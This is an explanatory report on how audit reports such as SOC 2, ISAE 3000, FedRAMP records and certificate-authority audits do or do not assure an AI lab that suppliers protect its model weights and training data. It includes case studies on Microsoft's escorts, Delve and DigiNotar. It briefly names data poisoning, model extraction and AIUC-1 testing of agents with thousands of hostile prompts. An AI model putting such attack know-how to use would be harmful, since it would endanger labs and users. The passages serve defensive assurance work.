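| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same subjects over a period | Also the tests of each control and their results |
| SOC 1 | Controls that could affect customers' financial statements | As in SOC 2, including a Type 1 or Type 2 version |
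| ISAE 3402 | The same subject as SOC 1, under an international standard | Much the same as in SOC 1 |
| ISAE 3000 | Almost any subject with suitable criteria, at limited or reasonable assurance | The criteria, a summary of the work and the conclusion, sometimes with detailed tests |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company's system for managing information security | The scope and dates, but no test results |
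| ISO 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI | The scope and dates, but no test results |

SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 reports are easy to overvalue. C could have an excellent SOC 1 report because it bills its customers accurately, and L would learn almost nothing from it about L's own weights. ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance outside financial audits, suits L better because the parties can choose criteria for the purpose. For example, C could hire an accountant to examine the exact statement that nobody at C can log in to L's machines. US accountants can do similar work under the AICPA's attestation standards. C would have to agree to the examination, and the result would be of little use to its other customers.

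Companies tend to blur these distinctions when they announce their results. In April 2026, a press release from the customer-service software company Boost.ai, *Boost.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification for Enterprise Grade Conversational AI* (2026), claimed "100% compliance with zero exceptions" and listed the result alongside ISO 27001 and ISAE 3402 "certifications". But SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 produce auditors' reports, not certificates, and ISAE 3402 concerns financial reporting. The SOC 2 examination covered three months starting in September 2025, so the tested period had ended about four months before the announcement. A clean three-month report is still useful evidence, and the company planned a 12-month period for 2026. But the "100%" applies only to the items the auditor tested, and the press release does not give the number of items.

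### What the standard criteria leave out for AI

As of August 2026, according to Tevora, SOC 2 examinations still used criteria from 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022. The AICPA wrote the criteria for information systems in general, and they have no separate requirement to protect model weights or to check a lab's training data for tampering. Whether an auditor tests either depends on how the provider applies the general criteria.

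A computing provider could treat an AI lab's model weights as confidential information and show its auditor that it encrypts everything in storage. The auditor could test the encryption, find no exceptions and give an unqualified opinion. But nobody would have tested whether the provider's staff could copy the unencrypted weights from a machine's memory while the model runs.

The optional category of processing integrity has a similar limit for training data. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorization. V could meet all of this by delivering every label to L exactly as its workers entered it, even if one worker had deliberately entered thousands of misleading labels. Finding this kind of attack, called data poisoning, requires someone to check the labels themselves.

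The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that writes security standards, has tried to fill such gaps with its AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of controls for AI systems. In June 2026 it released instructions for auditors, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). A "model provider" here is a company that develops, trains and distributes models, so the instructions apply to L. C and V supply L but aren't model providers in this sense.

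The Cloud Security Alliance gives the most useful instruction for L's auditor, which is to obtain existing reports, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. An auditor who did this would notice if L's cluster was missing from C's description. Under its guidelines, the auditor should also get a complete inventory of the models the company developed or changed during the period and check it against the training job logs. That goes further than the PCAOB's rule, under which a reader may never learn how many items an auditor sampled from.

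The guidelines are also more specific about attacks on AI. Auditors should check that the company tests its models against data poisoning and against extraction, in which an attacker tries to get a model's contents by questioning it. They should also verify that the company signs weights and saved copies, tracks their versions and validates them before use. A digital signature lets L detect whether someone has altered its model, but it does not stop an administrator from copying the model. Confirming the signatures would therefore give an auditor no evidence about L's promise of secrecy.

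The matrix is voluntary, and the Cloud Security Alliance leaves much to the auditor's judgment. L's auditor could adopt the guidelines as criteria or use them to decide what to ask C. Either way, a SOC 2 report from C would contain the answers only if C had asked its own auditor to cover those questions.

### What the AICPA issued on AI in 2026

The AICPA has begun to add AI to the SOC 2 criteria. In *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, Umesh (2026) reported on a draft that the AICPA opened for comment in October. The draft includes new points of focus on data poisoning, the management of training data, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, AI governance, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions. Umesh does not list the protection of model weights.

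The comment period runs until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. C's report for the first half of 2027 will therefore probably follow the old criteria. Even after the change, V might not need a control against data poisoning, because the draft lists one among its points of focus, and the existing guidance does not require a company to address every point of focus.

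In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria could matter to L as much as the controls. If a description had to show which customers' training clusters an examination covered, L's auditor could spot a gap in coverage before reading any of the tests.

Other work by accountants concerns companies that *use* AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and their auditors, covers how a provider's own use of AI could affect a SOC examination, through problems such as poor data or unreliable models. COSO (2026) published guidance in February on controlling generative AI in tasks such as reconciling accounts. The AICPA has a practice aid on AI in financial reporting and audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An auditor could use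 these to ask whether C relies on an AI system to approve administrator access, but they are less relevant to whether C protects L's AI system.

The AICPA also has a new product for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The product combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

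An AIUC-1 assessment covers how a particular agent behaves. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells these assessments, says that an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs while AIUC attacks it with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba contrasts this with ISO 42001, which covers how an organization governs its AI. If L sold a customer-service agent, an AIUC-1 certificate would give L's customers evidence about the agent that a SOC 2 report alone would not. But the hostile prompts would not reveal whether someone at C had copied the model behind the agent, because copying a model doesn't change its answers.

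### What the public can find out about existing reports

Outsiders can usually learn that a SOC 2 report exists but not read it. Accountants restrict these reports to the company, its customers and others who know enough to interpret them, and companies commonly require readers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The SOC 3 report is a shorter version for the public, which contains the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

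Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish SOC 3 reports for their clouds and lists of the services their auditors examine. An outsider can check whether a standard storage service is in scope, but would find it much harder to check a cluster built for one AI lab. GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports, but a customer would need the full report to see which sites it covers and whether the auditor tested the separation between customers who rent the same machines.

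OpenAI and Anthropic also advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports. OpenAI says its report covers products for business customers, such as its API and ChatGPT Enterprise. This helps a customer such as a bank that wants to know how OpenAI protects the customer's prompts, but it does not establish that anyone examined the clusters where OpenAI trains unreleased models. In January 2025, Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate, which shows that a certification body approved its system for managing AI. The announcement did not include any test results from Anthropic's computing suppliers.

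## Subcontractors left out of the report and duties left to the customer

B runs the building that houses L's machines, so C's SOC 2 report can be clean without including any tests of the doors and cameras around them. Accountants call a provider's own provider, such as B, a subservice organization. The audit firm Schellman gives data center hosting as a typical example. C has to decide how to treat B in its report.

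The PCAOB explains two options in AI 18, and the AICPA offers the same two for SOC 2 reports. Like the PCAOB's other rules for financial audits, AI 18 does not bind an audit of safety claims, but L's auditor can borrow its reasoning.

### The carve-out and inclusive methods

Under the carve-out method, C describes what B does but leaves B's controls out of both the description and the examination, and must say so. Under the inclusive method, C's description also covers B's relevant controls and shows which company operates each one, and C's auditor examines both companies. C, rather than its auditor or customers, chooses which method to use.

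The scope paragraph, which describes what the auditor examined, shows which method C used. The PCAOB gives an example of each method, using an imaginary trust company that outsources all its application processing to a computer firm. In the carve-out version, the auditor says what the computer firm does, notes that the description omits the firm's controls, and adds: "Our examination did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization." In the inclusive version, the auditor examines both companies and gives an opinion on both. The trust company could get an unqualified opinion under either method, but the carve-out opinion would not cover the firm that does all the processing.

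The inclusive method is more useful to L but much harder to arrange. C's auditor would need evidence from B, which is generally not the auditor's client. The PCAOB therefore tells the auditor to determine whether they can get that evidence, along with a letter from the subcontractor with representations about its controls. C would have to arrange any testing at B and coordinate the description with B. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* notes that this cooperation is hard to get, especially from large infrastructure providers that serve thousands of customers and already have their own reports. C might have more success if it leased B's entire building and could make cooperation a term of the lease.

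C may have a legitimate reason to choose the carve-out method. B may have its own auditor, who knows data centers better than C's auditor does, and L's auditor could then read B's report alongside C's. But C can carve B out even if nobody has ever audited B.

### Subcontractors without names

C has to describe B's function in enough detail for its customers' auditors to understand why it matters. According to the PCAOB, C ordinarily does not have to name B, but may if it thinks the name is relevant to customers. L's auditor might therefore read that "a third party operates the data center" without learning whose report to ask for. If L rented machines from two cloud companies that both used B's building, it might not learn this from either report. L could then think it had two independent suppliers when the same technicians could reach both sets of machines.

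Leaving out the function as well is more serious and can lead to a qualified or adverse opinion. But the PCAOB's rule covers only subcontractors whose work is significant to processing customers' transactions, so it protects L less than it seems to. B processes no transactions, so an auditor thinking about financial data could consider B insignificant, even though B's staff can touch the machines that hold L's weights. The auditor also has to discover B before objecting that C left it out.

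C can't mark physical security "not applicable" in its SOC 2 report. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) explains that a criterion remains relevant even when a third party does everything needed to meet it, so C has to describe how it meets the criterion through B. L's auditor should therefore find some mention of physical access in C's report, though perhaps no test of it.

### Complementary controls

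C's controls may be enough only if other companies have certain controls too. The controls that C's report leaves to those companies are complementary controls. SOC 2 reports usually call the ones left to B "complementary subservice organization controls." For example, C might list a duty to admit only authorized people to the building. The accounting firm Schneider Downs notes that a provider using the carve-out method must describe the types of controls it expects at the subcontractor. The controls left to L are usually called "complementary user entity controls," and might include keeping its encryption keys secret and closing the accounts of employees who leave.

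Because of these lists, C's clean opinion means that C meets the criterion if its own controls work and L and B each perform the duties on their lists. Under the carve-out method, C's auditor tests only C's controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests B's controls, but not L's. In the PCAOB's model inclusive report, the auditor states that they have done no work on the effectiveness of controls at individual customers. L's own auditor is responsible for checking L's controls.

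Suppose C encrypts L's storage with a key that L controls, and L keeps the key in a file that all its employees can open. Any of them could pass it to a friend at C, who could then read the weights. C's report would still be clean and accurate, because keeping the key secret was L's job. C also writes one list of customer duties for many customers, so L may not be able to work out from a line such as "customers manage access to their own resources" what it has to do on a leased cluster.

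Accountants can also examine a company's whole cybersecurity risk management program, and in that examination the company cannot leave out its suppliers. An AICPA comparison with SOC 2 on the US Department of Labor's website (2022) explains that management is responsible for every control in the program, including those that third parties perform, and must describe them all. If L commissioned this examination, its description would have to include the controls that C and B perform within L's program. L would be answerable for those controls, but its auditor would still need evidence from C and B, and the examination would not settle who gives the auditor access to it.

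### Inherited controls in FedRAMP

The US government divides these duties more explicitly in FedRAMP, the program it has used since 2011 to assess cloud services that federal agencies want to buy. Many of these services run on other cloud services. A company that sells agencies a records system might run it on a larger company's cloud and "inherit" that company's data center controls instead of building its own.

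Under FedRAMP's *SSP Appendix A* (2023), a template for security plans, the provider had to record where each control came from. The main possibilities were:

| Source of the control | Who does the work | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider | An outside assessor |
| Shared | The provider and the agency | The assessor tests the provider's share |
| The customer | The agency | The agency |
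| Inherited | The platform underneath | An assessor, as part of the platform's own authorization |

Providers could inherit controls only from services that FedRAMP had authorized. If a company without an authorization did the work, the provider was fully responsible for the control. This rule is stricter than the carve-out method. B sells space in a building, not a cloud service, so C would probably have been responsible for the security of B's doors under this rule.

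A customer responsibility matrix showed the agencies who was responsible for each control. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) describes one such matrix, a spreadsheet in which the federal platform cloud.gov marked each control as its own responsibility, the customer's or shared, and explained which controls a customer could fully or partly inherit. Readers can spot a missing duty much faster from an empty cell in a matrix than from the text of a long report. But a completed cell shows only who is supposed to do the work, and the 2023 template did not require the provider to have the customer's controls tested.

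Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for the upper system to record the duties it has met and the controls it inherits. A SOC 2 examination of C does not oblige L to answer C's list in this way. When a customer uses software that runs on another provider's infrastructure, NIST says the official who approves the system must consider the controls at all three layers.

FedRAMP replaced much of this paperwork in 2026. The matrix is now among the archived templates marked "use with extreme caution," according to Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Under the new rules, which FedRAMP is phasing in through 2027, providers keep a record of their security decisions instead of a security plan. For each control in the older certification track, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires providers to explain how they address the control, including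 anything inherited from another cloud service, and to include independent checks. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) also requires providers to document third-party resources that could affect federal data, why they use each one, and the measures that reduce the risk.

FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type 2 report as a starting point for Class A, its lightest certification. But FedRAMP (2026) warns providers that writing only "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful," and asks for a summary that reviewers can understand without searching the report. These rules cover cloud services for federal agencies and do not bind L's auditor, who could still use the old matrix as a worksheet.

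### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

A detailed security plan can also leave out the people a customer most needs to know about. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To meet this requirement, Microsoft had the engineers describe each job and send the commands to "digital escorts," US citizens with security clearances, who pasted them into the federal cloud.

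Microsoft used staffing companies to hire escorts. One, Insight Global, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement. An Insight Global escort told ProPublica that the team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers and developers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He also thought the engineers in China could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

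Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department's IT agency, DISA, in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who asked for access. ProPublica reported that the plan did not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors. It also did not refer to Microsoft's operations in China. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

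It is less clear what the outside assessor, Kratos, knew. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos for its annual assessments, as the government's process allowed. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened personnel could include foreign workers. The assessors may have missed this, or known it and thought the plan was adequate.

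Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said it monitored the escorted sessions closely and screened requests for safety through an internal review called Lockbox. It stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud, but did not comment on the omissions from the plan.

A customer should not have to guess the right question to learn that a provider is working around one of its rules. Microsoft has a point, since the plan did describe escorting and a reader could have asked who the unscreened people were. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department who had not known about the practice, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor." But the department's rule was about nationality, and "non-screened" could also describe an American waiting for a background check. ProPublica did not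 establish that any of the engineers had misused their access, so the case is evidence only of poor disclosure.

A list of subcontractors would have included the staffing companies but not the engineers in China, who worked for Microsoft itself. L's auditor should therefore ask C who does each job, who employs them and where they work. If C writes that only "authorized support staff" can access the cluster, L still doesn't know whether they are C's employees, contractors or people in another country who dictate commands to someone else.

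The Defense Department later restricted work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in those systems, according to ProPublica. FedRAMP's new rules require providers to identify the resources that could affect federal data, and FedRAMP (2026) defines "information resource" to include personnel. That should make it harder to leave out a remote support team, although the definition does not mention nationality.

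### Following L's promise through three clean reports

Suppose L, C and B each have a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for January through June 2027. L's report carves out C, and C's report carves out B. L's auditor manages to get all three reports and compares them with the controls L's promise depends on.

In the table below, "tested" means an auditor tested the control at the company that operates it. "Assumed" means a company has accepted the duty but no auditor tested it. "Nobody's" means no company has accepted the duty.

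| Control | What the auditor finds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| L encrypts every copy of the weights before it reaches C's storage. | C leaves this to customers. L's auditor tested it. | Tested |
| C removes an administrator's access within a day of the administrator leaving. | L leaves this to C. C's auditor tested a sample. | Tested |
| B admits only people on C's list to the building. | C leaves this to B. B's auditor tested the entrance. | Tested |
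| C takes people off the list when they no longer need to enter. | B leaves this to C. C agreed to it in its contract with B, but C's auditor did not test it. | Assumed |
| L closes the cluster accounts of employees who leave L. | C leaves this to customers. L has a rule, but L's auditor did not test it. | Assumed |
| Nobody at C can copy the machines' memory while L's jobs run. | L leaves this to C. C describes no such control. | Nobody's |
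| The cabinets open only for work that L has approved. | C leaves physical access to B. B leaves the cabinets to its customers. | Nobody's |

The gap in the last row arises because B's and C's descriptions each reasonably assign control of the cabinets to the other company. B rents space to many companies, so it guards the building and expects each customer to control its own cabinets. C relies on B to run the building, so it expects B to control physical access to the machines. C's auditor did not examine B, and B's auditor treated the cabinets as C's responsibility. A technician with a valid badge could open L's cabinet at night without causing an exception in any of the three reports. Encrypting the stored copies would not protect the weights in the machine's memory.

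L's auditor can find this gap without visiting the building by comparing the reports line by line. Every duty that C leaves to B should appear as a tested control in B's report, and every duty that B leaves to C should appear as one in C's. The comparison is impossible if C doesn't name B, and broad wording can make it misleading. "Physical access" on C's list seems to match B's test of the front door, so an auditor working quickly might tick it off without noticing that the test didn't cover the cabinets.

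To close the gap, C and B have to agree which of them controls the cabinets. B could install electronic locks that open only for a job L has approved, and ask its auditor to test them. But locks installed in July would provide no evidence about who opened the cabinets between January and June.

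## Checking that a report is authentic and its auditor independent

L's auditor found the gap at the cabinets by assuming that every line marked "tested" in the three reports was true. Those lines prove nothing if somebody forged a report or if the firm that signed it never did the tests. The auditor can check for both problems, starting with whether the document is real.

US rules on licensing, independence and peer review bind the accountants who sign SOC 2 reports, but not research organizations that evaluate AI models.

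### Confirming the report with the firm that signed it

A SOC 2 report usually reaches L's auditor as a PDF from C, which has the most to gain from altering it in its own favor. L's auditor should therefore ask the firm that signed the report to confirm its period, type of opinion and date. The auditor should get the firm's contact details from a licensing register, because a forger can put a false phone number on the report. The auditor can also send the firm the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that would change if even one digit in the report changed. The firm can then compare it with the hash of its own copy. The firm may need C's permission to reply, so L should ask C for permission when it asks for the report.

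The classic case of a forged confirmation is that of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, supposedly held about €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian member firm, had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. In December 2003 Bank of America said the letter was a forgery and Bonlat had no such account. Parmalat sought protection from its creditors within days.

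Grant Thornton had tried to get confirmation from the bank, but according to later accounts of the case, its request went through Parmalat's mail. That gave people at Parmalat the chance to intercept the request and write the reply. If the auditor had posted the letter itself, to an address it had found independently, and received the answer straight from the bank, it would have learned that the account did not exist.

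Deloitte audited the whole Parmalat group and relied on Grant Thornton's audit of Bonlat, much as L's auditor relies on C's auditor. Grant Thornton would have confirmed that its Bonlat report was genuine if Deloitte had asked, but confirming who wrote a report does not verify the evidence the author used.

### Licensing and peer review

In the US, performing a SOC 2 examination requires a state accounting license. The Delaware Code, for example, defines "attest" services to include any examination under the AICPA's attestation standards. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says that unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports as certified public accountants (CPAs) violate state law. Checking a license usually takes a few minutes. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy, for example, has public searches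 for accountants and firms, and its disciplinary orders are also public. L's auditor should look up the firm and the license number printed in the report.

A license is weak evidence of the quality of a firm's recent work. Peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of that work, is somewhat better evidence. Firms in the AICPA program need a review every three years, and Delaware makes this a condition of renewing a license, according to the Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. But a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. Until then, enrollment shows only that the firm is in the program, as Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out. L's auditor should ask for the date and result of the firm's last review.

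Even a completed peer review could miss a firm that issues the same report to every client, because a copied report can look reasonable on its own. In May 2026 the AICPA warned its peer reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may need to select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If the firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests without regard to each client's risks, the engagements are "nonconforming." The firm may then receive a deficiency in its own peer review report and face outside checks on its completed work.

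The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on June 1. Reviewers may never have compared two SOC 2 reports from a firm that passed before then, so an earlier pass is weaker evidence that the firm's reports weren't copied.

### Technical skill

Pawlicki says that a CPA doing this work needs deep expertise in subjects such as information security and privacy. Peer review gives L only indirect evidence of that expertise. A reviewer could pass a firm for its good work on payroll companies even if nobody at the firm had ever seen an AI training cluster.

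L's auditor should ask who tested C's machines, what similar systems they had tested before and how long they spent. The tests in the report are also good evidence of the skill and effort of C's auditor. If C's auditor only "inquired of management" to find out whether administrators can copy a machine's memory, the auditor either didn't know how to test it or didn't try. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed or overly automated examinations may rely too heavily on such inquiries.

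The number of reports a firm signs is another clue. If a firm's four examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and it signs 1,000 reports a year, they have about seven hours for each report, including planning and writing. Software can save a lot of time collecting evidence, but seven hours would not be enough to examine C.

### Independence from the provider and from its software supplier

C pays its auditor, just as Microsoft paid Kratos for its government assessments. The AICPA's rules allow C's payment but restrict arrangements that could compromise the auditor's judgment. Dozens of software companies have made such arrangements harder to spot by acting as intermediaries between providers and their auditors. These companies sell tools that collect evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and some also recommend the firm to carry it out.

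V, the annotation vendor, might buy software and an examination as one package that promises a report in two weeks. If the auditor gets most of its clients through the software company, failing V could lose it those referrals, which may be worth far more than V's fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) identifies this kind of dependence, and deadlines imposed by the software company, as threats to independence. The auditor has to set the examination fee, and a third party that effectively controls the fee may impair the auditor's independence.

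The contract can also restrict the auditor's access to evidence, for example by making the auditor pay the software company for it, or forbid "disparaging" the company in terms broad enough to stop the auditor from telling V about a problem. If the software company is responsible for part of what the auditor examines, the auditor must be independent of both that company and V. When no safeguard removes a serious threat, the auditor should turn down the work or the arrangement.

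Little of this would be visible in V's report, so L's auditor has to ask V's auditor who introduced the client, who set the fee and the deadline, and whether the evidence came from V's systems or only from the software company's dashboard. Advertising is easier to check. A guarantee of a "clean audit" may breach the AICPA's code, and the auditor is still responsible if someone else does the advertising.

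### Whether the report describes this provider

Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that with some firms "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the logo has changed. Reports are confidential, so L's auditor usually can't get five from one firm. But a large lab has many vendors and may already hold several reports by the same firm that it has never compared.

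If L's auditor has only one report, they can compare its description of V with what L knows about V. A report on an annotation vendor, for example, should cover the annotators and the tool they type into. Shared wording in the policies is normal, but a test result unrelated to its control needs an explanation. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, suggests being curious when dozens or hundreds of organizations all report no incidents.

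### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup that sells SOC 2 preparation software, reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of writing auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. DeepDelver also alleged that the company supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that audit firms simply signed the results.

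The main evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, which linked to hundreds of draft reports. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduced, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that the spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports and blamed human error for the exposure. He called the accusations false.

DeepDelver found the same clumsily worded sentence about endpoint security in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts. This is fairly weak evidence, because the sentence was in the system description, which is management's part of the report. Customers who bought the same software could have accepted the same wording.

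The test results are harder to explain, because by DeepDelver's count all 259 Type 2 drafts had identical tests and conclusions. According to the drafts, no company had reported a security incident, made a significant change to key staff roles or lost a customer, so the auditor could not test the controls that those events trigger. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of getting through its audit period without a significant staffing change, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000. Even at 99 percent per company, it would be only about 7 percent.

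Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its business. In another draft, apparently made as a test, the company's name was "g."

An auditor could have discarded this text and written a proper report, but DeepDelver said that finished reports matched the drafts. In the example given, a company called Ziina, the final report differed from the draft only in having a digital signature from the audit firm Accorp. If that was typical, the drafts were much more than a starting point. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence than either version, since they should show what the auditors tested and when.

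DeepDelver alleged that over 99 percent of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used Accorp or Gradient, a certification firm, and that both operated from India behind nominal US addresses. A false claim about where a firm is based would be a reason to check its license, though an Indian office is not itself evidence of bad work. One draft report had the cover of another firm, Accorian, but contained Accorp's license number. L's auditor would have caught that by looking up the number. A careful reader could also have caught a mistake in the report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company. Duos Edge said the examination covered all five SOC 2 categories, but DeepDelver found tests only for security.

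If the allegations are true, asking Accorp whether it had signed the reports would not have exposed any of this, because Accorp would have said yes.

Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it ran an automation platform and did not issue compliance reports. It later said that it did not fake evidence and that independent, licensed firms collected the evidence and issued the reports. In April, Kaushik blamed a "targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought the service under false pretenses and taken company data. He also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard," and announced a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for all customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Delve defended its policy templates as standard across the industry, which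 is a fair answer on the shared policies but does not explain identical test results.

The startup accelerator Y Combinator parted ways with Delve. A proposed class action in federal court later named Delve as a defendant over the March data breach at Mercor, the annotation vendor. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM, a software supplier that had also used Delve, negligently failed to protect workers' and applicants' personal information. These claims are also only allegations, and they concern the breach more than the truth of the 494 audit reports.

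The AICPA's response has been general. The Journal of Accountancy published its warning about templates in February, before DeepDelver's post, and the ethics guidance and the alert to peer reviewers followed in April and May. None of the three is a finding against Delve or its auditors. Pawlicki said that most providers hire credible firms, but she did not say how many don't.

### How browsers check audit letters automatically

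Makers of web browsers face the same problem as L's auditor, and they have automated part of the solution. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file. Each browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts, and in general any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so one careless authority puts users of every website at risk.

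Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft cannot inspect all these authorities themselves. They require regular audits, mostly under either WebTrust, a scheme run by the Canadian accountants' body CPA Canada, or European standards from the body ETSI. The auditor writes a public letter, which the authority submits to the Common CA Database that the browser makers share. The database then validates the letter in several steps:

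1. The authority enters the auditor's name, the audit standard, the dates and a link to the letter.
2. A program downloads the letter and extracts its text. The letter should be on the website of the auditor or CPA Canada, where the authority can't edit it.
3. The program compares the auditor, standard and dates in the letter with the authority's entries.
4. It searches the letter for the fingerprint of each certificate that the audit should cover. A fingerprint is a hash of 64 characters, so a match with the wrong certificate is practically impossible.
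5. It flags whatever doesn't match, and people at the browser makers deal with those cases and any problems the auditor reported.

The fingerprints are the part most worth copying. C's SOC 2 report might describe its scope only as "the cloud platform", so L's auditor couldn't tell whether it included the leased cluster. If C's auditor listed an identifier for every machine in scope, L could check the list against its own register in seconds. A match would show which machines the examination covered, but not how well the auditor tested them.

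### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had certified it against an ETSI standard. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and created at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for any google.com address. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran.

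In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in, revoked the false certificates it found and kept quiet. The attack became public in late August because an Iranian Gmail user asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

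Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, found that DigiNotar's certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so an intruder with one administrator's password could reach them all. The password was weak, the servers had no antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated programs. An auditor could have tested for these weaknesses with ordinary methods. The automatic validation that browser makers use today would not have helped, because the audit was real and the auditor was a famous firm.

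### Who finds the problems

DigiNotar could be an unlucky exception, so it would help to know how often audits catch failures before outsiders do. In 2019 Nicolas Serrano, Hilda Hadan and L. Jean Camp published a study of 379 incidents at certificate authorities. They recorded whether the authority had disclosed each incident itself. That doesn't give a success rate for audits, because an authority might disclose a problem that its auditor or its own staff found, or that an outsider had reported to it privately.

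Individual cases suggest that audits miss serious problems. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. WoSign had been passing its audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, and Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept that firm's audits. L's auditor can likewise refuse reports from a firm whose earlier work turned out to be poor, even if the firm still has its license.

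Symantec also had regular audits in 2015, when Google found in a public log certificates for google.com that one of Symantec's brands had issued without permission. Symantec called them tests and at first counted 23, across several companies' addresses. Google soon found more, and a second search by Symantec turned up another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

### What public certificate logs added

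Engineers at Google designed the logs, known as Certificate Transparency, after the DigiNotar attack. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it normally sends a version of it to several independent logs. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to include the certificate, and the website sends these promises to the browser. Chrome has required them for all new publicly trusted certificates since 2018, and Apple and Mozilla have similar rules. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested.

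The logs also make it hard for their operators to remove an entry later. A log hashes each certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The operator signs that final hash. Changing an old certificate would change the final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier one could detect the change. Proving that a certificate is in a log of *n* certificates takes about log₂(*n*) hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

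Public logs expose an unauthorized certificate only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025 and admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

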